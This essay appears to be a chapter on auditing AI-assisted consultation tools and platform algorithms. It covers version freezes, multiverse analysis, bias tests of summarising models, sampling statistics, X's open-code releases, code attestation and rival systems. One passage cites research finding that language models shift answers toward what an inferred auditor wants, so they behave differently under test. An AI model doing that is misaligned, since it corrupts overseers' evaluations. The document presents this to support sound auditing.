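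A notice period gives people time to object before a change takes effect. Facebook's 30-day review in 2009 did this, though the later votes had little effect. By contrast, Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk announced a new Community Notes feature in a post on X without giving a release date. The period should be long enough for an outsider to test the new version against the old one. Security faults can't wait that long, so the operator could make an emergency change immediately, as long as the change lapses after 14 days unless an independent reviewer confirms it.

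During a consultation, the operator should freeze the whole system. Otherwise, participants in the first and last weeks may use different tools, and no one can compare their answers fairly. Miller and colleagues show that a freeze is practical even on a large platform. For four weeks in June 2026, X paused updates to the Community Writer's code, settings and models, and to the feeds that supply it with posts, so that the researchers could measure a stable system.

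A council that rents a model should make the supplier promise to keep the tested version available until the consultation ends. Using the same version throughout means its faults remain, so the organisers should decide beforehand which are serious enough to repair. After a repair, they should rerun the affected stages and publish both sets of results.

Before each release, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side on the same material and show participants only the old version's output. The results need to be compared by group as well as overall. Suppose a new version files 60 of 2,000 responses, or 3 per cent, under different themes. If 40 of those 60 came from the 100 people who wrote in non-standard English, the update has reclassified 40 per cent of that group's responses and about 1 per cent of everyone else's.

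A side-by-side run can't show how people will react, because nobody sees the new output. It would not have revealed the algorithm's effect on whom people followed. For changes that might influence behaviour, the operator should first give the new version to a small, randomly chosen group who have agreed to take part, and compare them with the others for several weeks.

Before releasing a change, the operator should decide what would trigger a rollback, such as a fall in ratings from the group that rates the summaries lowest, and let someone outside the development team order one. The operator also needs to keep the old model, prompt and settings working, because it can't restore a version that the supplier has deleted.

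Rolling back a system doesn't retract what people have already seen. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note on X that wrongly claimed a video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but Columbia Journalism Review reports that screenshots of the draft spread and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted.

If a faulty version has influenced a consultation, the organisers should tell the participants what went wrong and repeat the affected round with the restored version. They should also let people withdraw or rewrite comments they made in response to the faulty output. If the participants can't take part again, the organisers should mark the affected results and warn the decision-making body before it decides.

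## Testing whether a system tilts its results

Comparing the results of a tool's old and new versions shows what an update changed, but not whether the old version already favoured one side. To find a tilt that was there from the start, an auditor has to compare the tool with others its designer could reasonably have built.

### Rerunning the designer's choices

The auditor can work in this order:

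1. List every choice the designer or operator made between the question and the published result.
2. For each choice, write down the alternatives that a competent and fair-minded designer might have picked.
3. Run the same inputs through the system under each alternative, and under combinations of them.
4. Count how often the result changes.
5. Where it changes, ask whom the actual choice favoured.

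For Polis, the list would include how the software fills in missing votes, how it maps and groups participants, how many groups it can report, and which statements the convener rejected.

Multiverse analysis comes from psychology. Before researchers can run any statistics, they have to decide whom to exclude and how to code the answers, so the same raw data can become many different data sets. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed analysing all the reasonable versions and reporting every result. They used the example of research on whether fertility affects religious and political attitudes, where relying on a single version could mislead. The method is a thorough form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see how far the conclusion moves. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al.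 (2026) observe that researchers can often defend choices such as whom to exclude, but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) applied the method to the design of machine-learning systems. One aim was to prevent "fairness hacking", in which a developer tries many ways of measuring a system and reports the one that makes it look fairest.

For the hundred residents, housing won under three of the five rules and the park won under two, so the council should explain its choice of rule to the public.

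The auditor needs to test choices in combination because one choice can hide the effect of another. Suppose the council left the market off the ballot, which is reasonable since it comes last under all five rules, and then used plurality. Housing wins, and it still wins if the auditor only switches to Borda or only puts the market back. But if the auditor does both, the park wins. Across all ten combinations of rule and ballot, housing wins eight and the park wins two, assuming approval voters pick only one option when there are two.

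The count of eight out of ten depends on which alternatives the auditor lists, so it doesn't mean that housing has an 80 per cent chance of being the right answer. Someone who preferred the park could shift the count by adding several near-copies of Borda. The auditor should therefore publish the list before running anything, and let people who expect to dislike the result add alternatives.

When Gelauff recalculated the Polis groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups rose in 33 conversations and fell in nine. Starting each calculation from the previous one, as Polis does, therefore tended to produce fewer groups and may have hidden some small groups inside larger ones.

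Auditors also need to know how much the result varies when they change nothing, because a language model can summarise the same comments differently each time. If replacing the model changes 30 per cent of the themes in a summary, but rerunning the original model changes 25 per cent, the replacement accounts for little of the change in themes. Every test should therefore start with repeated runs of the unchanged system.

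### Four tests of a language model

The simplest test is to shuffle the comments and run the model again. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, with each set in all six possible orders. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The summaries were closer in meaning to the article that came first, whatever its stance. The difference was only 0.02 to 0.04 on the similarity score, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect. Zhu and colleagues found no consistent pattern with 500 or 1,000 short comments, so order may matter more when a model reads a few long texts.

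Ma also cites an experiment in which sorting tweets by dialect could make summaries favour whichever group came first. A consultation tool could accidentally favour one region in the same way if it loaded that region's responses first. Random shuffling spreads every group evenly through the input, so the auditor should compare summaries of shuffled responses with summaries made in the order the operator uses. This comparison can't detect a model that neglects the same people in every order.

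The auditor can look for that kind of neglect by planting comments in known proportions. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, built sets of 30 political tweets or eight product reviews. A third of the sets were split evenly between two sides, a third 75 to 25, and a third 25 to 75. They compared each side's share of the summary with its share of the input. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) used more than two positions, with one set of 80 reviews spread evenly over ratings from 1 to 10 and another that left out half of the ratings.

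Reversing the proportions of supporters and opponents distinguishes two kinds of bias. Suppose opponents of a housing plan write 25 per cent of the comments but get 15 per cent of the summary. If supporters also get 15 per cent when they write 25 per cent of the comments, the model under-represents minority views in general. If supporters get the full 25 per cent, the model is biased towards the plan.

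When planted comments go missing, the auditor can trace where the system lost them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit, examined which communities and posts the search retrieved, which comments it selected and how it rewrote them. The same approach would show whether a consultation tool filtered out the warnings about flooding, filed them under the wrong theme or dropped them while writing.

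Planting is also limited, because it can only test views that the auditor thought to include. Invented comments may be tidier than real ones, so a model could handle them well and still misread people who write in non-standard English. Real comments from an earlier consultation are better test material. The auditor should plant comments in a copy of the system, since planting them in a live consultation would deceive the participants.

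A third test is to replace the mediator model with one from another company. If the two models produce different group statements from the same opinions, the choice of model affected the result, although the test doesn't show which statement is fairer. If the statements match, the models may share a bias. Swapping models would not have exposed the neglect of minority opinions that Zhu and colleagues found in all 18 models they studied. Exposing a shared bias requires a comparison with something outside the models, such as a sample of comments that people have read and sorted.

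*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a published text analysis, swapping in different data, lists of verbal cues and algorithms. The results mostly pointed the same way as the original, and the choice of algorithm caused most of the variation. Some combinations produced no result, possibly because the software had failed to classify too many of the texts. Auditors should report such failures separately rather than count them as agreement.

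The last test is to remove the system prompt's instructions one at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did for the button that explains posts on X. If the tilt disappears when one instruction is removed, that instruction is a cause. But if two instructions both tell a mediator to stress costs, removing either one may change nothing, so the auditor should also run the system with all the optional instructions removed.

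An instruction to be fair is weak evidence that a system's output is fair. Huang and colleagues added "be fair with your output" to a plain request for a summary. In one of their tests, GPT-4o's summaries departed more from the mix of opinions in the input with the instruction (a score of 29.7) than without it (28.4).

The auditor must also decide what to compare a prompt with. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering, used the original system prompt of xAI's Grok 4 as its neutral baseline. This comparison can show whether a later prompt moved the model away from the original, but not whether the original was neutral.

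### A five-point gap

Suppose an auditor reads every comment in a consultation and finds that 15 per cent of commenters oppose any building on the site. The auditor then picks 200 claims at random from the tool's summaries and finds that 20 of them (10 per cent) express that view, compared with the 30 or so expected if the summaries were proportionate.

The standard error measures how far a random sample's share typically falls from the true one. Here it is

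√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap is about two standard errors. If the claims were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20.

This gap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't yet show that the tool is tilted. An auditor who checks 20 different views should expect about one such gap even if the tool is fair. The auditor should then draw a new sample, with its size fixed in advance, and test only this view. With 800 new independent claims, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. If the view still appeared in 10 per cent of them, the gap would be about four standard errors, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Adding claims to the old sample until the gap looks convincing would not be a fair test, because chance gaps appear and disappear as a sample grows.

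Claims from the same summary are usually not independent. If a model leaves a view out of its opening paragraph, it may leave it out of the rest. Suppose the 200 claims came from 20 summaries, with ten claims from each, and the correlation between claims in the same summary is 0.2. The sample then carries only as much information as

200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71

independent claims. The standard error rises to 4.2 points, and the gap shrinks to about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

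Taking more claims from the same summaries would barely help. With 40 claims from each of the 20 summaries, the standard error would still be about 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ten claims from each of 80 summaries. The auditor should therefore run the tool more times, on different random selections of comments.

*BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias tests for language models, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Bias scores estimated from 200 concentrated responses differed from the reference scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points for 200 responses chosen at random.

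An auditor can account for dependence within summaries, without knowing the correlation, by resampling whole summaries. The auditor draws 20 summaries at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, calculates the view's share, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of those shares gives a realistic range. Gelauff resampled whole Polis conversations in the same way, because votes in the same conversation are related.

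A gap that remains after these checks may still be fair. If the opponents of building mostly make one point in similar words while everyone else raises many, a summary that avoids repetition would give the opponents fewer claims. The auditor should read the opponents' comments and check whether each distinct point appears in the summary, then use planted comments to test whether the tool treats the same view differently when more people hold it.

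### Patterns and motives

A single tilted summary may be due to chance. If the tool omits flooding from its summary of the consultation in one run out of 20, the operator can reduce the risk by running it several times and comparing the results. If it does so in 18 runs, the system has a consistent fault.

An auditor can also look for tilt across consultations. Suppose the auditor reviews ten in which reasonable rules produced different winners, and in nine of them the ministry's rule produced the option the ministry preferred. If each case were a coin toss, the ministry would get its preferred option nine or more times out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation is valid only if the auditor did not pick the ten cases because they looked suspicious.

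A pattern still doesn't prove intent. A ministry that has used plurality for 20 years may be following habit, even if plurality suits it. Habit would be a much weaker explanation if the ministry switched between plurality and Borda depending on which helped it. Other evidence of intent includes officials choosing a rule after seeing the votes, messages about the effect they wanted, and a decision to leave a known fault in place.

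The auditor can recommend a repair without settling whether the bias was deliberate, since an unintended bias can also amount to capture. Intent matters more when the commissioner decides whether to keep the operator, because someone who tilted a system deliberately may do it again in a way the same test would miss.

### How audits fail

A system can pass a weak test without becoming any fairer. Regulators increasingly accept single scores as evidence that a platform is safe, according to Burnat and Davidson (2026) in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. They show mathematically that a platform can sometimes improve its score by changing how it presents harmful posts, even though users see just as many of them. They fix this by giving every version of a post the highest score that any version receives. In their simulated example with this fix, a platform that met the limit on its score could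 devote at most 23.5 per cent of its recommendations to harmful content, whereas the original score guaranteed no useful cap.

Summaries have the same weakness, since a rule that every view must appear somewhere could be met with one vague sentence at the end. The commissioner should therefore combine several measures, including ratings from the people the summary serves worst, and keep some test comments secret until the audit.

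An operator that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick one who asks easy questions, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Outsiders may struggle to tell such an audit from a rigorous one. It is safer for the commissioner or another independent body to choose the auditor, pay the fee and guarantee the right to publish the findings without the operator's approval. The operator's own tests can still be useful if it releases the data so others can repeat them.

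The version an auditor tests may also differ from the one people use. It may run an older model, have different settings or lack a filter. Access to the code doesn't rule this out, because a release can omit the live settings and prompts, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found. Auditors should check the version number and compare their results with a sample of the live system's output.

A model can also behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) examined the finding that language models lean left. When asked which answer the person behind a standard test prompt wanted to hear, models picked the one associated with Democrats 75 per cent of the time. The usual tests therefore partly measure a model's inference about who is asking. An auditor of a mediator model should give it opinions written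 as real participants write them, from people of different politics, instead of survey questions.

Auditors' own choices can also affect their findings. In *BiAxisBias*, three judges classified 8,000 responses, and combining their labels differently changed 171 of the verdicts. The two methods that Zhu and colleagues used to identify minority opinions picked out groups that overlapped by less than 10 per cent, so an audit that protected one group could overlook most of the other. Auditors should list their own choices alongside the designer's, rerun the audit under the reasonable alternatives, and publish every result.

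## Publishing the design: what open code shows and hides

Most audits depend on an operator's cooperation. If the operator publishes its code or records, anyone can audit the system, including people the operator would never have hired. How much they can learn depends on what it publishes, since companies use "open source" for anything from fragments of code to a record of every vote.

### What an operator can publish

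| What the operator publishes | Capture that outsiders could then detect |
|---|---|
| Code | An aggregation rule that favours one side, or a special case for one user |
| Parameters, such as thresholds | A higher bar for notes on one topic |
| Prompts | An instruction telling a mediator to stress costs |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | A slant from training, which outsiders can look for by running the model on any text they like |
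| Input data, such as comments and votes | Rejected statements, or a wrong count |
| Logs of what the system did each time | A change of model halfway through, or drafts the group never saw |
| A dated record of decisions | A rule that officials chose after seeing the votes |

Outsiders usually need several of these together. If the council with the empty site published only the residents' rankings, anyone could work out that housing wins under plurality and the park wins under Borda. They would need the code to see which rule the council used, and the record of decisions to see whether it chose that rule before the votes came in. Nothing on the list would reveal an option that nobody thought to propose.

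Published numbers can also mislead. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the posts didn't necessarily reach two to four times as many people, because a score affects reach through a complicated chain of users' reactions. Only Twitter could know the real effect, and only if it had run experiments.

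### A backwards walk through X's feed

X published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023 and a large update in September 2025. The feed is not a deliberation tool, but it shows how far a partial release can take an auditor. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, examined the 2025 version. It runs to about 615,000 lines, far too many to read from start to finish, so they began with the finished timeline and worked backwards:

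1. They used X's public statements to list the features it described as live or new, such as Grok's role in the feed and the paid blue checkmark.
2. They opened the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each feature.
3. They set aside any code that the feed never calls.
4. They traced every remaining signal to its source, until they either found the source in the release or reached something X had left out.
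5. They graded each component by how much outsiders can inspect, and recorded each missing piece as a dead end.

The third step kept the audit from reporting on mechanisms that X had abandoned. The release refers to 36 settings that it doesn't define, including one that let posts by verified authors skip a filter. All 36 belong to 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer uses, though the missing definitions make them look like secrets.

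To show how the method works, Bekavac and Mayer followed one reply by a paying user to the feed of someone who doesn't follow that user. A fixed rule first drops any post more than 48 hours old. A model not included in the release then predicts how likely the viewer is to respond in each of 15 ways, such as liking or reposting. The feed multiplies each prediction by a ranking weight and adds up the results. It multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 per cent of the original total.

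Those reductions are defaults, which X can override while the feed is running. All 30 ranking weights in the release default to zero. If X used those values, every post would have the same score, so the weights it does use must be set somewhere else.

### Four classes and 13 dead ends

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The formula that turns an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 | None |
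| II | The logic, but not the values X uses | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | The settings and data behind the reputation score; the 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok's labels and other components |
| III | Only a call to something outside the release | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post | Two ranking models; the service that scores how well a post fits a viewer's interests; the system that produces Grok's labels; the key to Grok's topic categories; the process that fills an index of "evergreen" videos |
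| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts | That table; the definitions of Grok's labels; the source of the verification badges that aren't blue; the whole product behind a video carousel |

"Evergreen" posts are ones that X selects for extra routes into people's feeds. The release doesn't show who selects them or how.

The published code leaves out most of what a critic would want to know. Outsiders can see that the ranking model receives an author's paid status, but not whether this ranks the author's posts higher. They can see that the feed can filter out posts Grok labels as spam, but not what Grok counts as spam. They also can't tell which kinds of behaviour the feed rewards.

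X released the 2025 update as a single commit, a batch of code changes saved together, which added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. Readers could easily find the new parts by comparing the code before and after. But X had not substantially updated the public code since July 2023, so readers can't tell when or why it made each change in those two years. Elon Musk had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

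### Decisions that moved into a closed model

The 2023 code contained explicit multipliers that favoured paying users. The 2025 code omits them, but its ranking model still receives authors' paid status and may have learned to favour subscribers, mark them down or ignore their status. Removing the multipliers therefore made the feed harder to check and did not necessarily make it fairer.

Moderation moved in the same direction. In 2023 outsiders could read the structure of the classifiers X relied on, but not their trained weights. The 2025 code can attach 13 labels from Grok to each post, and four filters can use Grok's classifications to remove posts as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Anyone can read the filters, but Grok classifies the posts. The code leaves the labels off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X has switched them on.

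One label gives a post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code says the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can log how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each viewer, and the release doesn't show what X does with those logs.

Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help auditors, but the model might label the same post differently if they ran it again. X stores the label it used, so Bekavac and Mayer also propose that it release a sample of stored labels. A council that uses a language model to sort comments should keep the labels for the same reason.

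X has partly replaced the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited. They did not examine the rewritten system, which X published separately in January 2026. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thought the new version less transparent than it first appeared, because a model now selected the posts. Musk had promised to publish updates every four weeks with notes on the changes, but *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (Jacobs, 2026) pointed out that he had kept earlier promises unevenly.

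In August 2026, X released code 10 to 15 times larger than its previous release, including filters and the weights given to different signals, according to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Publishing these weights fills one of the most important gaps in the 2025 release.

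The model's predictions still matter as much as the values. Suppose the new code adds up weighted predictions as the old code did, and the model predicts a 2 per cent chance that a viewer will copy the link to post A and a 50 per cent chance that they will like post B. If nothing else counts, A scores 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 and B scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so A ranks higher. If the model had put the chance of copying at 1 per cent, A would have scored 0.4 and ranked lower. Someone who knows the published values but can't check the predictions can't tell which post will rank higher.

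### Results that outsiders can recompute

Community Notes is far more open than X's feed, although X runs both. X publishes the scoring code together with the notes and ratings it processes. According to X's *note ranking code*, anyone who runs the code on the data files will get the scores and statuses that X had when it made the files. For an exact match, the first stage of scoring has to use data one hour older than the second stage's.

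*Request a Note* (2025) tried this and found that 99.7 per cent of the recalculated statuses matched X's own. That is strong evidence that X applies the rule it publishes, but the mismatches could be concentrated among the notes X displays, where errors matter most. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes, of which X had displayed only 43,782. A mismatch of 0.3 per cent in a set that size would be about 1,300 notes. If all of them were displayed notes, X would have handled 3 per cent of its displayed notes differently from its published rule. Researchers should therefore report the match rate for displayed notes separately.

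Chuai and colleagues also found that 30.2 per cent of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After X displayed a note, contributors with views similar to its author's rated it up, and those with opposing views rated it down. Notes on health, politics and posts by influential users were more likely to disappear. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors also disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning authors. X may not have chosen any of these patterns, but outsiders could not have measured them without the data.

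Researchers can also study the system's past. X doesn't publish its past estimates of each contributor's viewpoint, so *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reconstructed them week by week from the ratings that existed at the time. It used code from December 2022 and checked the results against a version from May 2025. Using the public data, the R Street Institute found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4 per cent of the total, between September 2025 and March 2026.

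Openness has also led X to make changes. A submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, says its analysis was possible only because X shares so much. It also says public criticism of slow notes prompted X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025.

Recomputing a result doesn't show that the inputs are complete. If X left some ratings out of both its own calculation and the public files, outsiders would get the same wrong answer as X. Contributors can check for this by looking for their own ratings in the data. Outsiders also can't reproduce the drafts of X's own AI writer, because it uses a version of Grok that X trained privately.

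The civic tools Polis and Decidim go further by using the Affero General Public License, which requires a city that changes the software and offers it online to make the changed code available to its users. Barcelona's city council began developing Decidim, a participation platform, in 2016, and the platform's users help to govern it. Polis's vote records also allowed Gelauff to recalculate the opinion groups.

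But open code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. The bug that switched off Polis's formula for choosing statements lasted 16 months. The code also doesn't show why a convener rejected a statement. If a city adds a commercial language model to write its summaries, that part of the system is closed.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

Participants see only what an operator's servers send them. The servers could be running the published program, last year's version, or the published program with an added instruction for comments about a particular building site, and all three would answer most questions the same way. Bekavac and Mayer, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, conclude that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it discloses.

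Reading published code more carefully doesn't help establish whether it is authentic. After Twitter's 2023 release, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the code as highly redacted but reported no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. A working forgery would probably have given the same impression.

In July 2026, Musk promised a stronger check. He said he would publish X's entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to confirm that X runs it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). Outside researchers reviewed the August release before publication, but reading code can't confirm what X's machines run. Even an inspection of those machines would confirm it only for the day of the visit.

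Recomputing every result from public data avoids the problem, because it doesn't matter what the server runs if its answers are right. Checking a sample isn't enough. If an operator secretly changes five of 10,000 results, someone who checks 100 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of missing all five. Recomputing everything takes little computing power for a voting rule, but it requires public inputs and a calculation that gives the same answer every time, and language models often give different answers to the same input.

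A reproducible build helps when participants install the software themselves. Two people who build an app from the same source code often get slightly different files, for example because each file contains the time it was created. If developers remove these differences, anyone can build the app from the published code and check that the result is identical to the app on their phone. The main drawback is the engineering time this takes. But a matching app doesn't show what the operator's server does with the comments it receives.

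Hardware attestation can show participants whether a server is running the published software. A chip in the server calculates a fingerprint of the software that the machine has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A participant's app can compare the signed fingerprint with the published one and send nothing if they differ. Apple announced a system like this in 2024 for AI requests sent from its devices to its servers. In tests on Nvidia's H100 chips that year, most language-model requests slowed by less than 7 per cent, so the delay is modest even for large models.

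Attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody tampering with the machine, which the operator often keeps in its own building. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to forge attestations. The fingerprint must also cover the system prompt and the model. Otherwise, an operator could attest that it runs the right program while giving it new instructions.

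Cryptographic proofs don't need a trusted chip. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of its model. With each answer, it also publishes a proof that this model produced the answer from the stated input, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights. However, the proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM reported in 2024 that one run of a model with 13 billion parameters could be proved in under 15 minutes, whereas running such a model normally takes seconds at most. Newer methods are probably faster, but the largest commercial models are probably many times bigger, and longer inputs take more time to prove.

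Even at the 2024 speed, a council that needed 20 short summaries from a model of that size could produce the proofs in five hours. X's feed considers about 1,700 posts each time someone opens it, so proving every ranking would be impractical. Cryptographic proofs may therefore suit small deliberation tools long before they suit social networks. But a proof would show only that the operator used a particular model, and that model could still be slanted.

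For now, a commissioner can get most of the benefit by using a fixed version of a model with public weights and publishing the prompt, the inputs and every draft. Outsiders can then run the same model many times and see whether the published summary looks like its usual output. This would catch a large hidden change but not a small one.

### Does openness help manipulators?

X's August release left out the parts of its system that use Grok to predict whether a post will break X's rules. The company told reporters that publishing them would help bad actors and spammers. Bekavac and Mayer accept that platforms can't disclose every moderation rule without helping coordinated groups evade them. But they add that the release doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge whether security or commercial secrecy justifies a particular omission.

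*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated raters could sometimes make a note on X's Community Notes appear to have broad support when it didn't. The analysis depended on X's open data and code, and X has since deployed defences based on it. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, which gives them a reason to present the episode as a success for openness. But a company that kept its data private would have had only its own staff looking for the weakness.

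Manipulators can also influence ratings without seeing the code. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on one of its owner's posts. The note had been rated "helpful" but lost that rating after about a day. The reporters found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes unhelpful. Keeping the scoring formula secret would not have stopped these campaigns.

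Operators can reduce the risk by publishing the rule that produces a group's result but not the signals that catch fake accounts. Participants need to see the rule to know whether the result is fair. The fake-account detector can stay private if an independent reviewer can inspect it and confirm that it doesn't remove one side's supporters. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request private data from the largest platforms. The act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in the relevant article that excludes it.

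An operator can also delay publication. X releases Community Notes ratings 48 hours late, so manipulators can't use the public files to follow a vote as it happens. A consultation could wait until voting closes and then publish everything.

Another option is to tell people how the system treated them without publishing the detector. Alongside the August release, X began testing a page that shows users any labels on their accounts and posts that may limit who sees them. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. A consultation could tell every participant whether the software had filtered out their comment and why.

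Publishing the input data can also expose participants. In a village consultation with 30 people, neighbours could probably work out who cast which votes even without names, because knowing a few of someone's opinions may be enough to identify them. Organisers should tell people what will be published before they write anything. For small groups, organisers can publish only totals and give the full records to an independent reviewer. Outsiders then can't recompute the result, so participants should have a say in choosing the reviewer.

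## Keeping rival systems available

Published code and data can reveal that a system favours one side, but participants and commissioners still need another system to switch to. A rival system also produces a result they can compare with the first system's.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation serves badly can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively.

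Suppose the 25 residents who most want a market lose faith in the council's consultation and join a rival one. While they took part, residents preferred the market to housing by 60 to 40. Without them, housing beats both the market and the park by 40 to 35, so the departure of its critics lets the council report a clearer result, with housing ahead of both alternatives.

Losing a commissioner affects a supplier more than losing a participant, because the commissioner pays. But people won't leave over a bias they haven't noticed, so being able to compare different systems' results matters as much as being able to switch.

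### Three ways to have a rival

A commissioner can run two systems side by side or make suppliers compete for a contract. Anyone can also fork an open system, which means copying it and putting someone else in charge of the copy.

| Arrangement | How it limits the designer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | A supplier that tilts results may lose the next contract | At least two capable bidders, staff who can judge them, a contract the commissioner can end, and records the next supplier can read |
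| Parallel systems | A tilt in one system may show up as a difference between the results | The same inputs for both, separate operators, money for both, and a plan for disagreement |
| Fork | An operator that makes unwelcome changes may lose its users to the copy | An open licence, the data as well as the code, people to run the servers, and participants willing to move |

Competition protects the commissioner better than it protects participants. Suppliers compete to please whoever signs the contract, so a ministry that wants flattering reports can hire a company that will write them. Parallel systems and forks can also limit the commissioner if someone else runs the second system or can start the fork.

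### Taking the data along

A council can change supplier halfway through a consultation only if it can take its records with it. It needs the comments and votes, the time of each, the moderators' decisions and the links between duplicate comments. The contract should name the file format, and the council should load a sample export into another tool before the consultation opens.

A shared format must also define what each entry means. Suppose 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass. Polis counts a pass as a vote, so its formula gives an agreement rate of 61/102, or 0.60. A rival tool that read the same file but ignored passes would calculate 61/82, or 0.74.

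Weinberg, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that law, rather than a company's terms of service, should govern citizens' contributions. The data would stay within the jurisdiction of the democratic body that collected it, and commercial reuse would require explicit democratic authorisation. Participants should also be told at the start that a replacement supplier may receive their comments, because otherwise the council may lack permission to switch suppliers.

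Bluesky, a social network, shows how portable data can work. It runs on an open protocol, a published set of rules that other services can also use. Lidovky.cz's *Evropské sociální sítě přibývají. Uživatelé ale dál upřednostňují ty americké* reports that its writer moved his account data to Eurosky, run by a non-profit in the Netherlands, in about half an hour, though he had to fix a few small problems by hand. Eurosky still relied on Bluesky for some key functions.

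Blacksky's organisers went further and built their own app and infrastructure on Bluesky's protocol. They had started with a feed for Black users on Bluesky, but wanted more control over moderation and governance. Writing for Blacksky, Rando (2026) says in *Blacksky Isn’t Just Another Bluesky. Here’s the Difference* that it serves more than 3 million people. Like a fork, Blacksky let a community change who was in charge without starting a separate network from nothing. Such moves take time, and Sheffield (2025) wrote in *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky’s decentralized aspiration isn’t reality* that the protocol was so complicated that not even the biggest alternative network had managed to become independent.

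A rival that needs the original operator's permission can disappear at any time. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that X had shut off Nitter and Xcancel, two services that let people read X posts without using X directly.

### What happened when users could choose

Since 2023, anyone on Bluesky has been able to publish a custom feed, a rule for choosing and ordering posts, which other users can read instead of the company's own feed. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, examined 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Bluesky doesn't publish subscriber numbers, so they counted each feed's likes instead. About 44 per cent of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

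Creators blamed some of this on Bluesky, which doesn't show custom feeds prominently to new users. The company also had fuller records of what people click and view, though it has begun to share some of them. Most creators relied on a few outside tools, one of which hosted 85 per cent of all feeds in 2024. That year, Bluesky's own servers still held 98.9 per cent of users' data. By the end of the study, the most-liked custom feed was a personalised one much like those on large platforms.

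Defaults matter for moderation too. Bluesky's own moderation service applies to every new account, but users have to find and subscribe to rival services. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) say this limits the rivals' reach. Bluesky also runs separate services for five countries to comply with their laws, and users there can't change those settings.

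The open protocol helped outsiders judge the default service because it makes every moderation service's log public. Singh and colleagues agreed with 83.7 per cent of the service's decisions in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, however, the service had caught only 22 per cent of those they considered harmful. Anyone could run the same test on a rival service before subscribing to it.

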